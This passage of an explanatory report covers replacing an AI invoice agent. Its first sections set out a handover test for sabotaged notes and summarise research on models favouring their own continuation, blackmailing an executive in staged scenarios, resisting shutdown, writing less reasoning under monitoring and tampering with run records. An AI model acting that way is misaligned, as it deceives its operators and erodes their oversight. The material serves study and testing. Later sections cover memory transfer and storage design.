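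- one group learns that the other model is covering for two weeks, after which the agent resumes;
- a second group learns that the other model is replacing it for good;
- a third learns that its permanent replacement is a newer version of itself.

The two-week cover matters because a bare request for handover notes would reveal the replacement. It also gives each group the same kind of reader with the same needs, so the difference between groups is the agent's own future. In the third group, the copies are told about a newer version of themselves, but the same outside model reads the notes, which keeps the scores comparable.

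The successor starts with an empty memory store and one set of notes, and works through 200 new invoices on which the exceptions matter. Let *s* be its success rate with the notes, *s*₀ its rate with no notes, and *s*₁ its rate with a complete list of the exceptions. The value of the notes is

*h* = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

Suppose the successor manages 75% with no notes and 95% with the full list. With notes from the temporary-cover group it reaches 91%, so *h* is 0.8. With notes from the replacement group it reaches 87%, so *h* is 0.6. That drop would be worrying, but one pair of runs couldn't establish it. With 200 invoices in each run, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so a four-point gap could easily be luck. Twenty copies in each group would bring the error under one point, though it would be somewhat larger if the notes vary a lot from copy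 to copy.

The score should depend on the successor's work, because a grader who only reads the notes may reward good prose. Checking which exceptions are missing also helps. If the replacement group mostly omits rules that the successor could not have worked out from the ledger, that suggests withholding. If the notes are thinner throughout, the announcement might only have distracted the model or made its task less clear.

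Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, although a short search of preprints can't rule one out. The existing work on replacement measures what models recommend, or what they do in a staged emergency.

### How models behave when they face replacement

The closest study is *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). They gave 23 models benchmark scores for an installed system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. Each model judged 1,000 scenarios twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the installed system when it has that role, and switching when it is the candidate. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7%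 for a version of Grok 4.

As the installed system, many models cited switching costs or operational risks that appeared nowhere in the scenario, but as the candidate they dismissed the same costs. That reversal shows their bias. An objection alone would not, because a real agent may be citing genuine costs. In the earlier example, a two-point upgrade took about 25 months to break even, so an agent that objects to one may be right.

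Even the reversal can be interpreted in more than one way. When the researchers asked one model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge as an outsider with no role, it mostly kept the old system if the gap was small. In those cases, the candidate oversold itself. Over all scenarios, however, the candidates' answers tracked the outsider's verdict, while those of the installed systems in the most biased models did so weakly or not at all. The models may also have been arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them. The version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning had a rate of 77%, which fell to 32% when it was explicitly instructed to accept replacement. A strong drive to survive would perhaps not have been so easy to override, though the remaining third of the scenarios is still a lot.

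Migliarini and colleagues also ran a version with real product names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. The researchers couldn't tell whether this preference came from training data about product families or from deliberate tuning by the vendor, which would be selection in the sense above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred the other way, accepting replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores. These models are all at least a generation old now, but a company choosing a new vendor still has good reason not to ask its current agent which to pick, or at least to also ask a model with no stake in the choice.

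*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) shows how an agent with memory might argue for being kept in service. The researchers trained a small model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, it played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user asked several times for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending its own continued availability, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up. Because the researchers trained this behavior in, the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary models do the same. It is also hard to tell from the wording whether an agent has a personal stake in continuing, since the researchers wrote comparison training answers without such a stake, and those also recommended continuation and cited operational losses.

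Experiments with staged emergencies have produced more dramatic results. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", summarized in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested were sometimes willing to do harm when they met obstacles to their goals. In one scenario, Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) also found that models may take risky actions when something threatens their survival. Blackmail in a contrived crisis is very different from leaving a supplier's surcharge out of a note, and a model could easily do one without the other.

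Researchers also dispute what such experiments measure. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents resisted shutdown, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda answered that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance. Conflicting instructions could also spoil a handover test. An agent told to both clear every invoice and write its notes by Friday may write thin notes because it ran out of time, so the testers have to specify which task comes first.

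Developers' own reports add a little evidence. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document released with the model that describes its testing, Anthropic noted that the model more often prioritized having channels for input, such as being consulted on its successor's development. Asking to be consulted is different from resisting replacement. A company whose agent makes a similar request could grant it and treat the agent's answer as advice from an interested party.

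### When the model suspects a test

All these results are less reliable because models often suspect they are being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Such suspicion sometimes changes what a model does. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the same model's system card, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. In the study by Migliarini and colleagues, adding a sentence that called the scenario an evaluation cut the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B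 from 33% to 20%, while the rate for the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

If the model has probably inferred the purpose of the test, it is only mildly reassuring that the replacement group writes notes as good as everyone else's. Worse notes would be stronger evidence, but still not conclusive, because a model trained on many stories about threatened machines might imitate them.

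Reading the model's reasoning helps less than it used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

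If the manufacturer has already decided to change vendors, it can avoid part of the problem by telling one group of copies about the change and leaving the others on routine work, since the scenario then contains nothing false for the model to detect. A company that has already switched may not need an experiment. The invoice agent reads the invoices mailbox, so the logs show when an email about the end of the contract first reached it. Staff can compare the notes it wrote on similar cases in the six weeks before and after that day. They should use logs that the agent has no permission to edit, because OpenAI has also reported, according to the same article, that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs.

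## Testing whether a new model can use the old memory

Even if the invoice agent wrote its notes in good faith, its successor may perform poorly with them. How poorly depends on the two models and the form of storage. Goyal and Ray measured both effects in September 2026 by having two models build memories from the same events and then answer questions from each other's stores.

### How the experiment worked

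Goyal and Ray scripted 48 histories of invented events and wrote 160 questions for each. The questions cover direct facts, values that change over time, contradictory reports, relations that take several steps to follow, and things that go by more than one name. All names and values are random codes, so a model can't have learned the answers in training and has practically no chance of guessing them. A program can also mark each answer right or wrong without using another model as a judge.

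The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small enough to run on a company's own hardware. For every history, each model wrote a fixed-schema graph and notes of up to 128 kibibytes (about 130,000 characters). Each then answered the questions from its own store and from the other model's. Raw history and retrieved passages were the controls, because no model has to write them.

Before the main runs, the researchers checked that scores fell when they removed the memory and recovered when they supplied the right evidence. These checks exposed four bugs. The researchers also recorded four hypotheses, each predicting an effect of more than five percentage points, in a digitally signed version of the study files. By then, they had already changed how much of the evidence the questions depended on had to be kept in the notes, lowering the minimum from 90% to 60% because no setting reached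 90%.

Their main measure is retained performance. Let *P*(A, B) be the accuracy of reader B on memory that model A wrote, and *c* the accuracy of pure guessing, which is effectively zero here. For a move from A to B,

*R*(A→B) = (*P*(A, B) − *c*) / (*P*(B, B) − *c*).

A value of 1 means the new model performs as well with the inherited memory as with its own, and 0.8 means it keeps 80% of that performance. The value can exceed 1 if the old model wrote better notes than the new one would have.

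### What happened when the models swapped memories

| Memory | Llama's accuracy as reader | Qwen's accuracy as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama's graph | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen's graph | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Raw history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Suppose a company moves from Llama to Qwen. Qwen scores 0.472 with its own notes and 0.339 with Llama's, so its retained performance is 0.339 / 0.472, or about 72%. Although Qwen does much better than Llama when given the raw history, the company's agent would answer fewer questions correctly after the upgrade, 33.9% instead of 37.6%. If the company moved from Qwen to Llama instead, Llama would score 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, a retained performance of 126%.

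Most of the apparent incompatibility between the two models comes from Llama's poor notes. Both models do better with Qwen's notes, and results depend much more on which model wrote the notes than on which one reads them. If the problem were that each model had trouble with the other's way of writing, Llama would do best with its own notes. In preliminary runs with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, even though Llama's were longer.

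This also explains why two of the four hypotheses failed. One predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance when the writer changed, averaged over both directions. But the loss of 28 points in one direction and the gain of 26 in the other almost cancel, and Goyal and Ray, who computed the average history by history, got a slight gain of 1.5 points. The other predicted that notes would lose at least five points more than graphs, and it failed for the same reason. The average is the wrong figure for a company, which moves in only one direction. When it replaces a weak model with a stronger one, that may well be the direction with the loss.

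The graphs differed by an average of only 0.04 points between writers because both models had to fill in the same slots. However, the researchers had built the schema from the fields of the events they asked about. This matters when a company chooses a form of storage, because its schema would have no slot for an alloy surcharge unless somebody had thought to add one.

Retained performance can also be high when the inherited memory is poor, because it compares that memory only with the new model's own. With its own notes, Qwen was about half as accurate as it was with the raw history. If Qwen's notes had been as poor as Llama's, retained performance might have been close to 100%, but the agent would still have failed most of the questions.

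### Where the notes lost information

To find the cause of the errors, Goyal and Ray tested how much extra help improved the readers' accuracy. With notes, accuracy averaged 41.6% over all pairs of writer and reader. It rose only to 45.2% when the reader was given exactly the notes that should have contained the answer, but to 91.9% when it was given the original event. So the errors usually occurred because the answer was missing from the note or damaged in it, rather than because the reader couldn't find the right note or understand the facts.

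By this calculation, about 80% of the notes' 58.4-point deficit from a perfect score arises when a model writes them. The deficit includes errors a model makes even on its own notes, so the 80% isn't writing's share of the loss from switching models, though writing accounts for 89% of the errors in the worst direction, Qwen reading Llama's notes. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes the same bottleneck in systems where one model condenses a document for another, and finds that larger condensing models pass on more information.

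Retrieval keeps the stored text intact, but the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Supplying the right passage raised accuracy from 55% to 91%. The search was deliberately simple, returning eight passages with no second ranking step, so a commercial system would probably miss less.

### What it costs to repair a store

The second measure is cost to recover, the price of the cheapest repair that brings the new model close enough to its performance on its own memory. Let *ρ* be a method of repair, *b* a budget, *c*(*ρ*, *b*) the cost, and *P*(*ρ*, *b*) the new model's accuracy after the repair. For a target share *X*, such as 90%,

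*C*(*X*) = min *c*(*ρ*, *b*), over all *ρ* and *b* for which *P*(*ρ*, *b*) ≥ *X* · *P*(B, B).

If no repair reaches the 90% target, the cost to recover is infinite. The table gives the number of histories that reached the target and their median cost.

| Repair | Llama's memory, for Qwen | Qwen's memory, for Llama | Median cost per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the notes alone | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | no successes |
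| Rewrite the notes from raw history | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 | $0.76 |
| Recompute all embeddings | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the graph in the shared schema | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | close to zero |

Rewriting from the notes alone fails because no model can restore a fact that the notes left out. It can also damage the notes. Llama already did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so when its rewrite of them missed the target, the rewriting had presumably made them worse. In a separate attempt to adapt the notes to the new model's style, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

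Having the raw history makes repair possible but doesn't guarantee it. Qwen rebuilt 34 histories to the 90% standard and 22 to the 99% standard. Llama rebuilt none because it reached its output length limit every time before finishing, and a higher limit might have changed that. Averaged over both directions, repair from raw history scored 8.9 points higher than repair from notes, which was one of the two hypotheses confirmed. A company that deletes its agent's logs to save space gives up this option, but keeping every email and conversation for years creates privacy and security problems.

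### A half-converted search index

The other successful hypothesis concerned the mixed search index described earlier, in which old and new embeddings sit side by side without causing an error. Goyal and Ray measured how many questions the readers answered correctly with each version of the index:

| Index | Accuracy | Gain over old index |
|---|---|---|
| Old embeddings only | 42.6% | |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 4.96 points |
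| All new | 54.5% | 11.90 points |

The half-converted index loses nearly 60% of the possible gain. But it is still more accurate than the old index, so an engineer who compares the two would see an improvement and might leave the conversion unfinished. The safe procedure is to build a second index next to the old one and switch only when it is complete. In this test, recomputing everything cost about a cent per history.

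For very large collections, Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes a small converter as a cheaper interim measure. Trained on a sample of texts with both old and new embeddings, it converts the new model's embedding of each query into its old-model equivalent, so the old index remains usable. In tests with a million items, this recovered 95–99% of the search quality of re-embedding the whole collection. However, *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that if the company means to complete the migration, reusing an old index only postpones the cost of recomputing it.

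### Evidence from larger models

The experiment is limited because both models are several generations old and have fewer than ten billion parameters, the facts are scripted, and answering questions about a history is only part of what an invoice agent does. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the strongest current models, but in 2026 several other groups published comparisons of writers and readers that are relevant to its conclusions.

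Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring result in *ContextFact*. They tested every combination of five writers (models that build the memory) and five readers (models that answer from it), including Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,540 questions about long conversations. Changing the writer while keeping the same reader moved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, whereas changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1 points. Opus 5.5 scored 93.96% on memory it had built itself and 93.57% on memory from Qwen3.5-27B, a far weaker model, so it retained more than 99% of its performance.

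*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports a similar result for three fast commercial models that both wrote and read memories. With another model's memory, they scored between 0.4 points lower and 1.7 points higher than with their own. In this system, the model organizes notes by topic, and each note links to the original conversation, which the reader can open. When the researchers blocked access to the original conversations in a test with one reader, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.3%.

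However, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, found large losses with seven commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model took notes on some background text, then answered questions using every model's notes. On two sets of questions, models scored 13.7 and 25.9 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test used only 34 questions from each set and the models were told to leave the final answer out of their notes. Yang and colleagues also trained two small models to rewrite notes to suit the writer and the reader, and the gap nearly disappeared. This conflicts with the finding that restyling doesn't help, perhaps because missing facts were less of a problem in these notes.

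Better models probably explain some of the difference between the good and bad results, but not all of it. Huang and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from Opus 5.5 when GPT-4.1-mini, an old and cheap model, had written the memory. Their software gives the model writing the memory detailed instructions on what to extract, and it goes back to the original dialogue to check and complete the result. The invoice agent's notes are closer to the free-form notes that transferred badly, since the model chooses what to write in the Harlow file, so the manufacturer may lose a point or more.

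An organization can predict where some of the losses will be. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a year of synthetic records for each of 20 invented people and changed the model that maintained the memory. At least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 were values the model had to compute from a person's own definition, such as "important contacts" defined as people with a certain number of meetings in a certain period, although only six of the 48 items in each memory were of this kind. These tests used models of up to 27 billion parameters. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 computed such values correctly 92% of the time after a change when it was given every relevant record, but only 50% when it was given a selection.

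### Measuring what the memory adds

All of these tests ask questions about the past. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, had agents do a job, handling 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. They compared agents with no memory, with their own, and with the other model's:

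| Model | No memory | Own memory | Inherited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |

By the formula above, with chance at zero, Sonnet's retained performance is 31.4 / 39.7, or 79%. But Sonnet could do 24.8% of the work without any memory, and that part was never at risk. A stricter measure counts only what the memory adds:

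*v* = (inherited − none) / (own − none).

Sonnet gains 14.9 points from its own memory and 6.6 from the inherited memory, so *v*, the share of the memory's value that transfers, is 44%. In the earlier example of a company switching agents, *v* determined the break-even month.

The 44% figure overstates *v* because the agents' own stores started empty and filled up during the test, while the inherited stores were full from the beginning. By its fourth attempt, Sonnet with its own memory succeeded on 48 of the 97 requests, and using that result as the baseline lowers *v* to about 27%. Even at the end, Mistral did better with Sonnet's memory than with its own, another case of a weak model benefiting from a stronger one's notes. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which concerns methods for coding, GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of tasks without memory, 54.3% with its own, and between 51.8% and 52.8%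 with memory from two other models.

### A replacement drill for the invoice agent

The manufacturer can make the same comparison with its own invoices while the old agent continues to do the real work. On 31 October, the IT administrator freezes a copy of the memory store and a copy of the raw history. Neither contains anything about November, so November's invoices can serve as test cases. The new model processes them three times:

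- with no memory at all;
- with inherited memory, the old agent's store exactly as the company would export it;
- with rebuilt memory, which the new model has written itself from the raw history.

The tools, instructions and permissions stay the same in all three runs, and none of the copies can send email or touch the live ledger. The old model should also repeat November's work with its memory frozen, because its live work benefited from corrections that staff made during the month. The memory stays frozen in every run because gains from new material would hide a loss in the handover. In one experiment in *MIGRO*, a model that kept adding to its inherited memory scored 8.2 points higher than one with frozen memory.

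A small preliminary test can rule out a very bad model before the company runs a larger test. Goyal and Ray found that scores on 20 questions predicted scores on the other 140 fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, but the predictions were off by about ten points on average. Twenty questions about suppliers are therefore too few to approve a model.

For the full drill, the company needs two sets of invoices. A random sample of 400 shows how often the new agent would get ordinary work right. Most of those invoices will be routine, however, and the sample might not include a single alloy surcharge. So Ines also picks about 40 cases that depend on something in the store:

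- a Harlow invoice 2.5% above the purchase order because of an alloy surcharge, and another 2.5% above it for no stated reason;
- an old invoice from March, when the tolerance was still 2%;
- the disputed credit note;
- several cases that turn on the company's own definitions, for instance if it holds payments to any supplier with three disputes in 90 days.

The company should report the two sets separately, since a hand-picked set of hard cases would distort the overall success rate.

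The correct answers come from the ledger after staff have corrected it. This favors the old agent slightly, because a busy clerk may have approved its drafts without looking closely. When the new model's entry differs from the ledger, a clerk should therefore compare the two without knowing which is which.

The controller sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that has spent two months preparing the switch will be tempted to find that whatever it scored was good enough. A reasonable standard might have three parts:

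1. On the random sample, inherited memory costs less than five points compared with rebuilt memory.
2. The new agent with inherited memory does at least as well as the old agent.
3. None of the 40 chosen cases leads to a wrong payment.

Because results vary by chance, the observed loss must be well below five points to show that the true loss is within the limit. Both runs use the same 400 invoices, so only the invoices that one run gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If those make up 12% of the sample, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.12 / 400), or 1.7 percentage points. The company would then need to observe a loss of about two points or less to be 95% confident that the true loss is below five.

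Suppose the new model gets 75% of the random sample right with no memory, 87% with inherited memory and 93% with rebuilt memory, while the old agent gets 90%. Retained performance is 87 / 93, or 94%, but the inherited memory provides only 12 of the 18 points that memory can add, so *v* is 67%. At 1,000 invoices a month, the six-point difference between inherited and rebuilt memory means 60 more errors a month. The new agent with inherited memory also does worse than the old agent, so it fails the drill.

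The company next takes the invoices that the new model got right with rebuilt memory but wrong with inherited memory, and gives the model the kind of help that the researchers gave their readers. A clerk first gives it the relevant note. If the model now gets the entry right, the search is at fault, and new embeddings or better settings may be enough. If the entry is still wrong, the clerk gives the model the original email. If that works, the note lost something, and the company needs the raw history to repair it. If the email doesn't help either, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions, and changing the memory won't fix it.

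In this example the rebuilt memory already works, so the company could use it. It should still check the old store for notes with no counterpart in the new one. If the mail system has deleted Harlow's June email and the logs don't quote it, the old note may be the only source for the 3%.

If all three runs score about the same, either the invoice work doesn't depend on memory or the harness isn't loading it. Asking a question whose answer is only in the store will show which. If the new model scores worse with inherited memory than with none, the old instructions are probably misleading it. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which memory from another model had this effect. If rebuilt memory does worse than inherited memory, the new model may write poor notes, as Llama did, or the raw history may have gaps. The company should then keep the old notes and perhaps have a different model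 write the new ones, since Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the model that writes the notes separately from the one that reads them.

The company may also find during the drill that it can't get the raw history out of the vendor's system. Without that history it can't do the third run, so it can't tell how much better the new model would do with its own notes, and it is unlikely to be able to restore what the old notes left out. It is better to discover this before giving notice. A pass applies only to moving from this old model to this new one, so the next candidate needs its own drill. That drill will also need new invoices, because the memory will by then contain the corrections from November.

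## Choosing a form of storage that outlives the model

The manufacturer chooses how the agent will store events when it sets up the memory. If a replacement drill later shows that the old notes lost something, it is too late to change how the agent stored last year's events. The agent can decide what matters when it writes a note, keeping a sentence about Harlow's surcharge and discarding the email, or it can keep the email and work out what is relevant when somebody asks. Deciding early produces a small store that people can read through. Keeping everything gives the agent far more to search, but nobody has to predict in June what an auditor will ask the following March.

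### What no later model can recover

The theoretical argument for keeping everything is the proposition in *MIGRO* that no reader can tell apart two histories that left the same stored memory, which already explained the loss of Harlow's earlier 2% tolerance. In the paper's example, a user tells one model that a project's budget is 17, tells its replacement that it is now 18, and tells a third model 19. Someone may later ask for the latest budget (19) or for the budget in version 1 (17). If each model overwrote the previous figure, the store holds only 19, whether the first budget was 17 or 12. The proof is that a reader asked for the version 1 budget gets the same question and the same memory in both cases, so it gives the same answer, or the same chances of each answer if it guesses, although the correct answer is 17 in one history and 12 in the other.

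The paper also calculates the minimum size of a memory. Suppose a history contains *N* independent yes-or-no facts, and a later question could concern any of them. There are 2^*N* possible histories and each needs its own stored form, so the store needs at least *N* bits. Answering the question takes only one bit. The store therefore has to be large, but the text that a model reads can be short if the relevant fact is selected after the question arrives.

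Summaries can still be useful. If nobody will ever ask about version 1, overwriting the 17 does no harm. Only experiments can show whether a model will find the right record in a complete store, because the proposition does not guarantee it.

### How MIGRO stores and finds records

The system in *MIGRO* keeps the text exactly and allows approximation only in the index. It works in four steps.

1. **Store an exact record.** The software tidies each new message, adds the speaker and date, and saves the resulting text with its place in the history. Later messages never overwrite it. The current model also compares the message with up to four preceding ones from the same session, and the software saves a link to the closest match. "Exact" refers to the tidied text, so a company that needs the original email must keep it separately.
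2. **Give the record an approximate address.** An embedding model turns the text into 384 numbers. Records on similar subjects share a rounded reference point, and each record adds a rounded offset of its own. The three budget figures get neighboring addresses but keep separate texts. Rounding shrank the address table by 91% and cost about half a point of accuracy.
3. **Choose evidence when a question arrives.** The software gathers up to 64 candidates by meaning and by keyword, and a second model ranks them. The software then picks 16 that don't repeat each other, adds linked records, and passes on at most 2,000 tokens in chronological order. When the researchers replaced all this with a plain search by meaning, the score on their main test fell from 54.2 to 44.8.
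4. **Convert the evidence for the receiving model.** Since models split words differently, an interface for each one joins the stored pieces into words and produces input in that model's own format. Without the joining, the score of one receiving model, Mistral 7B, fell from 45.5 to 40.0.

The paper shows when the rounding in step 2 is harmless. If rounding moves no address by more than *ε*, it changes no similarity score by more than *ε*. The top *K* results therefore stay the same whenever the scores in places *K* and *K* + 1 differ by more than 2*ε*.

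Step 4 is the least useful for most companies. It feeds numbers straight into the model's input layer, which requires access that vendors of hosted models don't normally give. As an alternative, the paper mentions passing the chosen records as plain text, which works with any model.

### Handing the memory from model to model

The researchers had Qwen 4B, a small open model, build a memory, then gave that memory to larger or different models in turn. They did the same with two other systems: Mem0, which extracts facts and overwrites them when they conflict, and PlugMem, which stores extracted knowledge in a graph. The scores are out of 100.

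| Model reading the memory | *MIGRO* | Mem0 | PlugMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, which built it | 54.13 | 52.12 | 41.89 |
| Chain A: Ministral 14B | 57.41 | 47.55 | 46.19 |
| Chain A: then Gemma 26B | 66.28 | 56.83 | 51.63 |
| Chain B: Mistral 7B | 45.69 | 44.06 | 38.60 |
| Chain B: then Phi (3.8B) | 49.77 | 44.72 | 36.30 |

Gemma is a more capable reader, so the rise to 66.28 doesn't show that the memory improved along the way. The researchers had not yet measured how well Gemma would do with a memory rebuilt from the full history. They did make that comparison for Mistral and Phi on Chain B, in separate runs. Mistral scored 45.48 with the inherited memory and 45.19 with a rebuilt one, and Phi scored 49.73 and 49.65. Both differences are within chance, so inheriting the memory did not measurably lower either score, and it avoided 740 passes over the history for each model.

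Much simpler methods also do fairly well. Mistral scored 19.26 with no memory and 41.55 with an ordinary keyword search over the history, a gain 85% as large as the full system's. For Phi the figure was only 37%, so the more elaborate selection is sometimes worth having.

All these scores come from LoCoMo, a test built on ten long conversations between two people, each spread over several dated sessions. Its 1,986 questions ask what someone said, when it happened or how several remarks fit together, and 446 of them have no answer in the conversation. For the other questions, *MIGRO* counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) objects that this measures phrasing as well as memory, since a correct answer in different words scores lower. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers. The researchers also chose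 their combined score after the runs. A lead of ten points is probably real despite these problems, but a lead of one or two may not be.

An agent can also remember a conversation well but fail to use what it remembers in its work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with near-perfect LoCoMo scores drop to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later steps of a task depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The invoice agent might answer correctly when asked for Harlow's tolerance but not look it up when a Harlow invoice arrives.

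### Summaries against the original text

The systems in the table differ in many ways besides what they store. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) kept the search, the answering model and the judge the same, and varied only whether the store held pieces of the original transcript or facts, decisions and reminders that a model had extracted from it. On LoCoMo, 43.9% of answers were correct with the transcript and 28.0% with the extracted items. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, the figures were 67.4% and 45.4%. In one of An's examples of how extraction loses information, "Please use type hints everywhere" becomes a note that the user prefers type hints, which omits "everywhere". The transcript cost 65% more per question, but about the same per correct answer. Storing both forms did about as well as storing the transcript alone.

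Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, which tested six published systems that build memories from conversations. None beat the best search over the raw history, which scored 78.0% on LongMemEval-S against 64.0% for the best of the six. On a second test, the search led by only 56.2% to 53.9%. Building the memories on LongMemEval-S took between six minutes and three and a half hours per conversation, a step the raw history didn't need. With a weaker embedding model, the same raw-history search scored only 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, and one memory-building system would have appeared slightly better. A vendor can therefore make its product look good by comparing it with a poor search.

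Zhou and colleagues also supplied the right evidence by hand, to see whether the systems had lost information or failed to find it. Four of the six still did substantially worse than the raw history, so they had lost information when writing it to memory. The other two had kept nearly everything, but they scored 21 to 22 points lower when they relied on their own search. Raw history had a similarly large gap, so a company that keeps everything should expect to put its effort into search.

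An organization can store everything without making the model read all of it. When Zhou and colleagues gave a mid-sized Qwen model up to 100,000 tokens of history, it answered only 22.2% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly. In An's test, a stronger model scored 60.6% with the full history and 67.4% with selected passages. The newest models may well do better, but they would still process the whole history for every invoice.

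Deciding what to keep at the time of writing does have advantages. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it helped very small models and models that could read only a few hundred tokens. The memory-building systems were also better at recognizing when the history contained no answer, by 15 points on one test. In conversations where An planted facts that fitted categories set in advance, the extracted items passed 81% of questions that combined several facts, against about 25% for the transcript. Fixed-schema graphs also scored high in Goyal and Ray's experiment. Payment terms and bank holidays fit preset categories, but the reason for a surcharge usually doesn't.

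### Whole documents for an organization

Many people write a company's documents, and a decision that changes an earlier one usually appears in a new document. If a company introduces a travel policy in spring, loosens it in summer and drops it in autumn, its files will contain all three announcements, since people rarely delete the outdated ones. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed for this situation. The memory stores each document whole with its date and, where known, its author, and no language model rewrites the text before it is stored. If a question concerns July, the software first excludes documents dated after July. It then searches by keyword and by meaning, merges the two rankings and returns 50 documents, with three places reserved for the most recent matches. The answering model uses the dates to determine which version applied.

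The researchers tested it on OrgMemBench, a set of 443 documents from one fictional organization over 18 months, with GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model. "Plain retrieval" in the table means searching long passages by meaning, with no date filter.

| Type of question | Mem++ | Plain retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that replaced earlier ones | 67.7 | 66.1 | 40.8 |
| Replaying the record for an audit | 83.0 | 40.9 | 25.1 |
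| Contradictions | 47.2 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| Chains of reasons | 21.5 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| All questions, including two other types | 57.6 | 55.0 | 36.9 |

Mem++'s overall lead of 2.6 points over plain retrieval could easily be luck, since the test had only 73 questions. When the researchers switched off an index that had no effect on what the model read, the score still changed by 2.0 points. Its lead of 13.1 points over the best system that extracts facts or notes is more convincing. The audit result also makes sense, since a system that overwrites old values can't replay them. But Mem++ did much worse than plain retrieval on contradictions, so the overall score is not a good enough reason to adopt it at a company where departments often issue conflicting instructions. The test documents had no author field, so the results don't show how much the author's name helps.

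Every method scored below 23 on chains of reasons, which require following a justification through several documents, so none can be relied on to reconstruct why the company did something. The remedy is for whoever makes a decision to record it in the same document as the reason for it and the earlier decision it replaces.

### Keeping memory separate from the agent

Even complete, well-dated records tie a company to one agent framework if no other framework can use them. Jayaram and colleagues explain that developers usually build memory code into one agent and write it for one database, so moving to another framework means rewriting that code or translating its files by hand. Lessons also stay wherever an agent first learned them. In one of their examples, a coding agent learns from a mistake that nobody should copy a service's test configuration into production. The lesson is stored in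 one developer's tool, where teammates can't correct it and their agents can't use it, and it disappears when that developer switches tools.

One proposal puts a separate layer of software between agents and storage. Agents connect to it through six operations: retrieve, write, consolidate, publish, delete and inspect. Connectors below it handle whichever database the company uses. The company can then change databases without affecting the agent, and a new agent needs only a connection to the layer. An open-source version ran without modification under four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and with three kinds of storage, which shows that the design is feasible. In a benchmark comparing a single agent with and without memory, memory raised task completion from 69.6% to 73.2%. The benchmark didn't test how much a lesson learned under one agent helps another.

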